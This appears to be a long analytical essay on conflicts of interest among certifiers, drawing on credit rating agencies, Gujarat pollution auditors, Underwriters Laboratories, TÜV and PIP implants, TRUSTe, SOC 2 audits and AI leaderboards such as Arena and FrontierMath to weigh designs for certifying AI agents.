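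Competition also changes how much a reputation is worth. In Camanho and colleagues' model, a rival gives an agency a reason to be honest, because the agency with the better reputation wins more clients. But the two also share the market, so each has less future business to lose. If a rival took half the business of the laboratory in the earlier example, the expected loss from inflating would fall from $360,000 to $180,000, so the provider's $200,000 would be enough to tempt it. Camanho and colleagues find that sharing the market usually has the larger effect, although competition does more to keep agencies honest when their reputations are close.

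### Before and after S&P changed who paid

S&P began charging issuers for ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie used the delay to test whether charging issuers affects ratings. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the gap disappeared. Moody's was rating the same bonds, so a healthier economy could not explain why the gap closed. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings saved issuers about 0.1% a year in interest, or $51,000 a year on a typical bond in 1974.

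The comparison does not show which agency's ratings had been more accurate, and S&P may have been too strict before. It might also have learned more about companies once they became customers, since agencies use confidential information only from companies that pay them. But S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in high fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, a pattern that capture predicts and the other two explanations do not.

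### Adjustments that favoured the issuer

For *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They could see what share of each CDO the agency's own model would have rated AAA and what share actually received that rating.

The agency's analysts could depart from the model, and 84% of their adjustments increased the AAA share. The average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points, according to Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft. The CDOs that the model rated worst received the largest increases. In the bottom fifth, the analysts raised the AAA share from the model's 42.6% to 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the model already allowed about 85%, they added almost nothing.

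Griffin and Tang found that good reasons the model may have left out, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, did not explain the analysts' adjustments. The CDOs with the largest adjustments also later suffered the worst downgrades, whereas honest judgement should have made the ratings more accurate.

The agency also departed from its published standards. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA CDOs met only its standard for AA, one category lower. Taking both departures into account, Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating.

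These data come from a single agency and do not show the analysts' motives. But they separate the model's results from what the staff did with them, which the downgrades alone could not do. The staff's errors at that stage overwhelmingly favoured the issuers.

There is also some evidence that issuers shopped for ratings. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, summarised by Ichimura (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely than others to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were larger. This is consistent with issuers showing a tranche to several agencies and keeping the only favourable rating, though they might also have bought a single rating for weaker products to save money.

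### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn studied how corporate bond ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch became a serious competitor. Fitch had been a minor agency for decades, but its share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, which let Becker and Milbourn compare the changes across industries.

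Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and adjusted for changes in its finances, the figure was about one in nine.

Ratings also became less informative. Companies rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with better ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. These figures come from one version of the analysis, but bond prices support the same conclusion. Ratings explained less of the difference in returns between bonds when competition was stronger.

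Becker and Milbourn found that company accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that defaults there had not become harder to predict. They also got similar results when they used Fitch's 1995 market shares to forecast its later growth. This makes it less likely that later events in an industry caused both Fitch's growth and the decline in the accuracy of ratings.

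Shopping probably did not cause the decline either. Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid, so issuers could not suppress a bad rating from them. Becker and Milbourn think the more likely cause is that competition left each agency with less future income to protect.

Competition does not always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that previously had only one rater. Other research found that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay these analysts, and their forecasts can be checked much sooner than bond ratings can. Who pays and how quickly errors are discovered may therefore matter more than the number of raters.

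### How much of the failure was capture

The agencies' defenders can cite their long record with corporate bonds. Even where Fitch was strongest, companies with junk ratings defaulted more than twice as often as the rest. Earlier studies of corporate ratings found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest, and found little sign of ratings shopping. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, argues that critics overlook the strengths of a system in which ratings are public and agencies have reputations to protect. But outsiders can check a corporate rating against the company's published accounts, while buyers of CDOs had much less information.

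Poor methods also caused some of the failure in mortgage ratings. Subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit, had not been common during an earlier housing slump, so the agencies had little relevant data. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* reports that S&P said in its defence that it had not foreseen the speed and extent of the downturn. In 2008 SEC examiners found that two agencies had not hired enough staff to keep up with the growth in CDOs, according to Risk.net's *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*.

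It can be hard to tell whether a poor rating results from a poor method or from capture. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults credit-rating companies* quotes an analyst who wrote in April 2007 that her firm's method covered less than half of a product's risk. She added that the product "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The method was inadequate, but the agency also had a financial reason to keep using it.

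By Griffin and Tang's figures, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, which is still above junk, if the agency had followed its own model and standards. Most AAA ratings on mortgage products eventually fell to junk. So departures from the model account for a large part of the fall, but a faulty model or the housing crash must account for the rest. The comparison is approximate because the BBB figure covers one agency's CDOs, while the figure for falls to junk covers two agencies and a wider range of products.

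Regulation made matters worse. Opp, Opp and Harris (2010) show that agencies can publish informative ratings even when issuers pay. But if the rules attach a large enough benefit to a high rating, investors will want that rating even when it is uninformative. The agency then has no reason to assess the product, and sells inflated ratings that let banks hold less capital. Opp and colleagues expect this to happen more often with complex products.

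The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said the collapse of the housing bubble triggered the crisis, but it also called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". The downgrades alone would be weak evidence of capture, because an honest agency with a bad model might have had to make them too. The analysts' adjustments and the change in who paid S&P are stronger evidence.

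### What the reforms changed

In 2008 the three main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay for a rating in advance, whatever the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, because it no longer loses its fee by giving a bad grade. Issuers can still get two ratings and publish the better one, so Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to disclose every rating they produce. They warn that an agency paid in advance may put less effort into accuracy, and suggest that a regulator should check its methods.

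Their model leaves out that an agency wants repeat business, which gives it a reason to remain lenient even if it is paid regardless of the rating it gives. The SEC had found that twelve firms arranged 80% of subprime mortgage securities, so a disappointed client could take away a large share of an agency's work.

Congress had by then given the SEC its first authority to regulate the agencies as an industry, and the SEC adopted rules on conflicts of interest in 2008, according to the SEC's *Clear and Consistent Rules*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their own rules, which addressed the problem that Opp and colleagues describe. But the act did little to change who pays for ratings, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. The Senate investigators wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. In 2019 and 2020, the SEC was still holding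 meetings on other ways to pay for ratings, according to Mandel.

Each alternative has drawbacks. Skreta and Veldkamp find that if investors ordered the ratings, the bias from ratings shopping would shrink, but the market for ratings might collapse because too few investors would pay for information that others could use for free. Investors who already own a bond also have a conflict of interest, because they do not want it downgraded. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends". Mathis and colleagues propose that a central trading platform, rather than the issuer, should arrange the ratings. For AI agents, a directory could do this by choosing a laboratory for each provider and passing on the fee.

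### Which conditions apply to AI agents

Certifiers of AI agents could easily come to depend on a few large clients. A laboratory with a thousand small customers loses little income by failing one of them. But if five companies supply half of its income, any one of them can offer something like the $200,000 in the earlier example, without mentioning a bribe, just by letting the laboratory know that it is considering a competitor.

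Agents are also complex products. Their test results vary with the scaffold, the choice of tasks and chance, so honest laboratories will often disagree, and providers will gain by shopping for the most favorable result. A certificate for "legal work" leaves much more room for disagreement and shopping than one for a fixed set of leases with an agreed answer key. A public test would also let providers adjust their agents until they passed, much as bankers used the agencies' free rating software to adjust securities until they got the rating they wanted.

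Some buyers of agents will be as trusting as the investors in Bolton and colleagues' model. An orchestrator may treat any badge as proof of quality unless its builder has specified which certifiers to accept. If governments or large companies required a certificate before hiring an agent, providers would pay for one even if buyers no longer believed it.

However, inaccurate grades can be discovered much faster for agents than for bonds. Many bonds come due ten or twenty years after they are sold, and only about 1% of the companies in Becker and Milbourn's data defaulted within three years. An agent may handle thousands of tasks in a week. If it is certified as succeeding on 92% of tasks but actually succeeds on 55%, checking 20 of them would almost certainly reveal the error. Reputation should therefore discipline laboratories better than it disciplined the rating agencies, at least for work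 such as coding, where failures are often obvious.

It will work less well when inflation is too slight for a buyer to notice in spot checks, or when errors are hard to see. An agent's wrong summary of an indemnification clause in a lease might go unnoticed for years, until the parties had a dispute, and by then nobody might remember which laboratory had certified the agent.

A directory could expose inflated scores sooner by retesting certified agents at random. The laboratory in the example gains by inflating a score only if the chance of exposure is below about 2.2%. Retesting one certificate in ten would raise that chance to nearly 10% for an agent whose score was badly inflated. The directory would have to test the same version that the laboratory did, or the laboratory could blame a low score on a later change to the agent. The directory would also have to be willing to stop listing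 a laboratory's certificates, even if the laboratory had certified many of its most popular agents.

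## Auditors, testing laboratories and trust seals

The studies of rating agencies compare grades using observational data. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the environmental regulator ran an experiment that changed the rules for only some auditors.

### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the regulator a yearly report from a private auditor. The auditor visits in three different seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. When the trial began, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for false reports.

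These safeguards did little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

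1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

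Near the end of the trial, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Restaurant scores in Los Angeles had similarly bunched at 90, but nobody had independent scores to compare them with. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules wrongly put 29% of readings within the limit.

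The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to between 5% and 6%, but did not end the practice. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

The result does not seem to come from better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. A direct comparison of each firm's readings with the colleges' points the same way, but it uses far fewer readings and is compatible with no difference.

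### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, that difference is about 43 milligrams per litre. It can exceed the legal limit of 30 because some plants discharged many times the permitted amount.

The worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator enforced the limit. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when readings were less than 50% above the limit, so plants had little reason to fear an accurate report of a small violation.

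The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

### What the trial can and cannot credit

All 233 plants got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed, or whether ending payment by the plants would have been enough on its own.

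Some evidence supports the bonuses. Reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old rules. But Duflo and colleagues did not assign the bonuses at random. They also showed auditors how their first-year readings would have scored, and that feedback may have had its own effect.

The evidence for the repeat checks is weaker. After the colleges had visited one of its plants under the old rules, an audit firm tended to report more accurately at plants under those rules, perhaps because it realised that checks could happen there too. An audit team could take on up to 15 plants. If each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, a team with 15 plants would face at least one check about 96% of the time.

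Higher pay probably did little by itself, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Random assignment would also be weak protection if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced one another, which is a good reason to adopt them all together.

A directory of AI agents could do so by assigning laboratories at random, collecting a fixed fee from each provider, retesting one agent in five and paying laboratories more for accurate scores. If a full test costs $2,000, a provider with 20,000 tasks a year would pay 10 cents a task for it. The retests would add an average of $400 per agent, or 2 cents a task. The total of 12 cents is still less than the 18.5 cents a task that proof is worth to a good provider in Mittal's example.

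The directory could not judge a laboratory's accuracy from one retest. Two honest tests of the contract agent, each with 200 fresh leases, would often differ by 3 points, so a laboratory that added 2 points to every score would be impossible to catch on a single agent. But over 25 retested agents, chance would typically move the average gap by only about 0.6 points, and a 2-point bias would stand out.

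Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might shrink over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, an estimate that depends mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### A laboratory founded by fire insurers

Another way to keep a certifier honest is to put it in the hands of the people who would pay for its mistakes. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-testing organisation, began this way. Fire insurers were worried about the new electrical wiring, and in 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, came to Chicago to examine the installations at the World's Fair. The following year he opened a testing laboratory in the city with the insurers' backing.

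Suppose a dangerous switch causes one fire a year in every 1,000 homes, and each fire costs the insurer $5,000. An insurer that covers 10,000 homes with the switch will pay $50,000 a year in claims, at least until it raises its premiums. The manufacturer would have to offer the insurer's laboratory a very large fee to make a false pass worthwhile. The rating agencies had no such stake, because investors bore the losses on the securities the agencies graded.

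An insurer's laboratory can err in the other direction, by setting a stricter standard than homeowners would choose. The insurer pays for the fires but gets little of the benefit when a cheap, slightly riskier switch brings electric light to more homes.

Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, and UL's mark became one of the best-known safety marks in the world. Its inspectors make unannounced visits to factories to check that products still match the samples it tested. UL set up a for-profit testing business in 2012, which sold shares to the public in 2024. UL's history suggests that a certifier can keep buyers' confidence for a long time while charging the companies whose products it tests.

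It is hard to say how much of this the insurers' early role explains. Electrical faults also leave burnt buildings for investigators to examine, and local electrical codes gave manufacturers a strong reason to seek the mark. UL's checks have not always worked. In 1980, the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the company had used improper practices to get UL's approval for its circuit breakers.

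### Breast implants with a safety certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical kind. By the time PIP implants left the market in 2010, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received them, according to FDAnews. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified that the implants met European safety rules. Under those rules, a manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier.

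TÜV maintained that it was only required to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. A surgeon or patient who saw the certificate would probably have thought it covered what was inside the implant.

A court sentenced PIP's owner to prison for fraud, but the company was bankrupt and could not pay damages, KTAR reports. The women's lawyers pursued TÜV instead. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. It ruled that a certifier with evidence of a possible problem must take all necessary measures, including surprise visits to the manufacturer, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

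In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix ruled against TÜV in another case, which involved more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court said TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. The court awarded each woman €3,000, or about €39 million in all.

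Other appeal courts reached different conclusions that year, and the cases returned to the highest court. In May 2023 it confirmed TÜV's liability, finding that the company had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance", according to the judgment, quoted in French by Le Quotidien du Médecin. After one of the 2021 rulings, TÜV had said that it acted diligently and that tracking down fraud was not its role, according to a news report archived by CIMPLE.

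The courts found that TÜV was careless, which does not prove capture. TÜV also argued, fairly, that a company determined to deceive its inspectors often can. But TÜV could have compared PIP's purchases with its output using only PIP's own records. A laboratory that certifies AI agents could similarly compare a provider's bills for the certified model with the number of tasks it sold. If the provider had quietly moved most of its customers to a cheaper model, the bills would be too small for that number of tasks.

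Liability gives certifiers some of the same reason to be careful that insurers have, but it works slowly. The final ruling came 13 years after the implants left the market. At the 10% yearly discount used earlier, a penalty 13 years away counts for about a quarter of its amount. TÜV did pay some damages before the final ruling. A small laboratory facing a €39 million award might close rather than pay.

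### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate can also be a bad sign. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* found that 5.4% of sites certified by TRUSTe were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The sample contained more than 500,000 popular sites, rated by SiteAdvisor, a service that warned users about risky websites. The difference remained after adjustments for site popularity and, roughly, site type. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

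TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site that earned it had to change something first. TRUSTe also pointed out that two sites Edelman had criticised no longer held its certificate, which Edelman (2006) accepted.

Part of the disagreement was about what the seal meant. TRUSTe judged whether sites met its standards for handling personal information, and a site could meet them while offering software that few users would want. But the seal included the word "trust", so a visitor could easily read it as a judgement on the whole site.

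This result reverses Spence's schooling example, where the able workers gained most from the signal. Suppose a seal costs $1,000 a year. A well-known shop would gain $500 in sales from it, because its customers already trust the shop. A dubious site would gain $3,000, because visitors would otherwise leave, so only the dubious site applies. Even if the certifier rejects 12% of such sites, applying is worth $2,640 on average to a dubious site, well above the seal's cost.

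Edelman's comparison in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* does not show that TRUSTe's seal made any site worse, and nearly 95% of the certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's checks. A stricter seal can be a better guide. The seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat tougher requirements, was a modestly good sign that a site was trustworthy.

TRUSTe also promised annual reviews of the sites it had approved. In 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of them.

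A cheap badge for AI agents would appeal most to unknown providers, some of them good newcomers and others with something to hide. A directory could find out which kind a badge attracts by giving the same tasks to random samples of agents with and without it.

### Delve and the security audits

Companies that buy business software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how the seller protects data. Chio, who runs the company Coverbase, writes that buyers tend to relax and move on once they have the report. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits.

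In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers accused the company of faking much of this process (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers invented evidence such as board meeting minutes, and used audit firms that signed without checking. The accusations drew on draft reports from a leaked spreadsheet. According to *The Delve Scandal*, a summary by Captain Compliance, another company in the industry, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the analysis shared the same standard wording.

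Delve denies producing fake evidence. It says that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent, accredited firms, and that it does not prescribe the final reports. It attributes the similar wording to common standards and to templates that auditors supply. In a second statement, Delve called the posts a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context".

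The more serious allegation is that there were finished test results for a company that had yet to submit its evidence. Shared templates would not explain that, although they could explain why hundreds of reports describe their methods in the same words. Judging the allegations depends heavily on what the auditors did before signing the reports, which the leaked drafts cannot show.

DeepDelver also describes a price that fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations. The lower price included a second certification and a 200-hour security test. If that account is accurate, Delve would have received at most $30 an hour for the test, even if everything else were free. In Gujarat, a price below cost was a sign that auditors were skipping work, but Delve had just raised $32 million and could have been selling at a loss to win customers.

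Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, parted ways in April 2026. Delve removed some audit firms from its network and offered customers free new audits, according to UDLAP's summary of a TechCrunch article. Its chief executive said it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Several customers said they were moving to competitors, according to Inc. The law firm Jackson Lewis wrote on 11 May that Delve still disputed aspects of the claims and that the situation was unfolding.

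The same month, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for these audits, issued guidance on SOC 2 work to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the guidance to the growing number of SOC 2 audits, so it may not have been a response to Delve. According to CertPro, the AICPA also planned closer oversight of these reviews from 1 June. It has since proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

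Peer review is much slower than the checks in Gujarat. Accounting firms in California undergo it once every three years, according to the Peer Review Oversight Committee's *2025 Annual Report*. Lema AI, a company that sells security software, writes that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. By then, a firm that worked quickly and carelessly could have signed hundreds of reports.

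If any certificates turn out to be false, much of the loss may fall on people who had no part in the audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may face legal consequences.

### Who sends the certifier its work

Timely checks by someone outside the certifier look more important than who pays. TÜV's customers, visitors to sites with TRUSTe seals and readers of SOC 2 reports mostly had to rely on the certifier's own diligence. Changing who pays is not enough on its own, and it is not always necessary. UL kept its reputation after manufacturers began to pay, and the payment rule in Gujarat was only one of four changes made there. The evidence comes from a few cases, most of them famous because something went wrong, and only Gujarat had a control group.

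Who brings the certifier its business also matters. If a compliance company refers 200 customers a year to the same audit firm, the compliance company is in effect one very large client, and the firm has a strong reason not to disappoint it, even though the 200 customers pay the bills.

A directory that assigned laboratories to AI agents would have the same power. The researchers who assigned the auditors in Gujarat wanted accurate readings, but a directory that earned a commission on every task might prefer laboratories that passed most agents. Random assignment would not help if the directory admitted only lenient laboratories. Someone without a share in the commissions would have to choose the eligible laboratories and order the retests.

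| Certifier | Who pays | Who chooses the certifier | Who rechecks | Who bears the loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely | People exposed to the pollution | Auditors wrongly put 29% of readings within the limit |
| Gujarat auditors, new rules | A central fund | Researchers, at random | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | People exposed to the pollution; inaccurate auditors lose pay | False reports fell by about 80% and pollution by 0.21 standard deviations |
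| Underwriters Laboratories | Insurers at first, later manufacturers | The manufacturer, under pressure from insurers and local codes | UL's own inspectors, unannounced | Fire insurers and property owners | The mark became widely trusted, though at least one manufacturer cheated |
| TÜV Rheinland and PIP | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Courts, years later | Patients, then TÜV through damages | France's highest civil court confirmed TÜV's liability in 2023 |
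| TRUSTe | The website | The website | TRUSTe, which the FTC accused of skipping reviews | Visitors to the site | 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of others |
| SOC 2 auditors used by Delve's customers | The audited company, directly or through Delve | The audited company, often from Delve's network | Other accountants, typically every three years | The audited company and those who rely on its report | Delve disputes the allegations, which were unresolved in May 2026 |

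## AI developers and the bodies that test their models

A provider that has never tested its own agent can still advertise the model inside it, for example by writing "Built on the top-ranked model" on the agent card. The claim may well be true, but the buyer has to trust both the developer that reported the score and whoever measured it. Some testing bodies take money from developers, and others depend on them for access.

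### Twenty-seven private entries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on 2 million of these contests and found that developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see their scores, and publish only the result they liked. Meta had 27 such entries on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

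Luck alone would make the best of 27 entries look better than it is. Suppose all 27 are equally able and their scores differ only because different people happened to vote. Each has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level, but the chance that at least one does is 46%. On average, the highest score is almost exactly two standard deviations too high.

Singh and colleagues report margins of error for their own entries that imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good entries would gain about 22 points by luck. That would raise its share of votes against an equal rival only from 50% to 53%, but leaderboard scores are so close together that a gain this small can change a model's rank. When the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked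 between them.

### The leaderboard's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. The organisers are right that a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but a developer allowed to choose between the two results would still publish the higher score, 1069.

LMArena also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had estimated from a simulation that private testing could add 100 points, but LMArena said this figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. The body of their paper now gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, although a summary box still gives 100 points from 10. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

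New votes reduce the effect of luck. If a developer picks the best of 27 entries after 1,000 votes each, and the winner then gets 2,000 new votes that count equally, the 22-point bonus falls to about 7, which is of the same order as LMArena's estimate. But the score is most inflated before those votes arrive, which is also when a newly released model gets the most attention.

LMArena's better argument is that the entries differ in ability. A developer that tests several versions and releases the best one has improved its product and partly deserves the higher score. Singh and colleagues found some support for this when they entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

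But this argument works only if customers can get the version that earned the score. Meta's published Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made this clearer and they were adding the publicly downloadable version. A provider that built an agent on the downloadable model and quoted the earlier score would have been quoting a different model's score.

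Private entries also give developers data, because each one brings in requests from real users. Singh and colleagues' share of these requests rose from 5.9% with one entry to 19.4% with three. When they trained models on such data, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions similar to those on the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% with none of the data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mix. The data helped little with other tasks. LMArena objected that a language model grades the answers to ArenaHard's 500 questions, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Even so, the result is a warning that a model can get better at a test without getting much better at anything else.

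Singh and colleagues disclose that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They argue that the leaderboard favoured a few large companies because some developers seemed not to know that they could enter several versions. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The policy still helps developers with the most versions to enter, even if it is open to everyone.

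### What Arena changed

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses part of the problem. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. A developer that publishes a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had stopped appearing in contests without notice, compared with 47 on the official list.

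Developers can still test several versions privately, and Arena still sends the results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to become permanent and public, and for a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. But once it starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop the test or withhold the score.

A buyer cannot tell from a published score how many private scores the developer discarded, or how much to allow for luck. Publishing the number of private tests would help, even without their scores.

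Arena now sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks, according to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an investor research report. Arena cannot easily change a score directly, because the public casts the votes and Arena releases part of the data. But it chooses what to measure, especially on the agent leaderboard it launched in June 2026, which relies on signals such as how often users have to correct an agent.

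Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one such choice. Until September 2026, the score for "steerability" measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena changed the formula to reward models that need fewer corrections, and noted that the old score had not captured this advantage of the newest leading models. The new formula seems better, because an agent that gets a summary right the first time should not score lower than one that fixes it after being corrected. It also favours companies that are likely to be Arena's best customers. Since Arena published the change and its reasons, outsiders can at least judge the formula on its merits.

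### Who pays for hard questions

A developer can also gain influence over a test by funding its creation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of hundreds of original, very difficult mathematics problems that it would keep secret. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

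In January 2025, after complaints that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding, Epoch said its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role sooner. It admitted that it should have insisted on more openness. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

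Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but both the model and the test conditions differed from those in OpenAI's December test. A developer that has the questions can raise its model's score without training on them, for example by trying different settings. Readers of the December announcement had no reason to consider any of this, because they believed the test was independent.

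*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) helps explain why a testing body might accept such a deal. As models improve, only the hardest questions still distinguish very good models from good ones, and few people can write those questions. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and test AI, workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. A testing body can charge only some of those who benefit from a good test, so Esposito and Zhang conclude that private organisations will spend too little on testing. A developer is one of the few parties with both the money and a reason to make up the shortfall.

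### Two models of a captured tester

Esposito and Zhang also model what a developer might do with its influence. Each question in a test has a weight *ω*, which a developer can change through effort *ℓ*:

*ω* = *ω*₀ + *λℓa*

Here *ω*₀ is the weight the question would otherwise have, *a* shows whether the question suits the developer's model, and *λ* measures how easily the testing body gives way.

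Suppose a legal test gives equal weight to leases and mergers, and an agent answers 95% of the lease questions and 60% of the merger questions correctly, for a score of 77.5%. If the provider persuades the tester to give leases 80% of the weight, the score rises to 88% even though the agent's answers are the same. The tester could get the same result by adding lease questions and retiring merger questions, and Esposito and Zhang think this form of capture is more likely.

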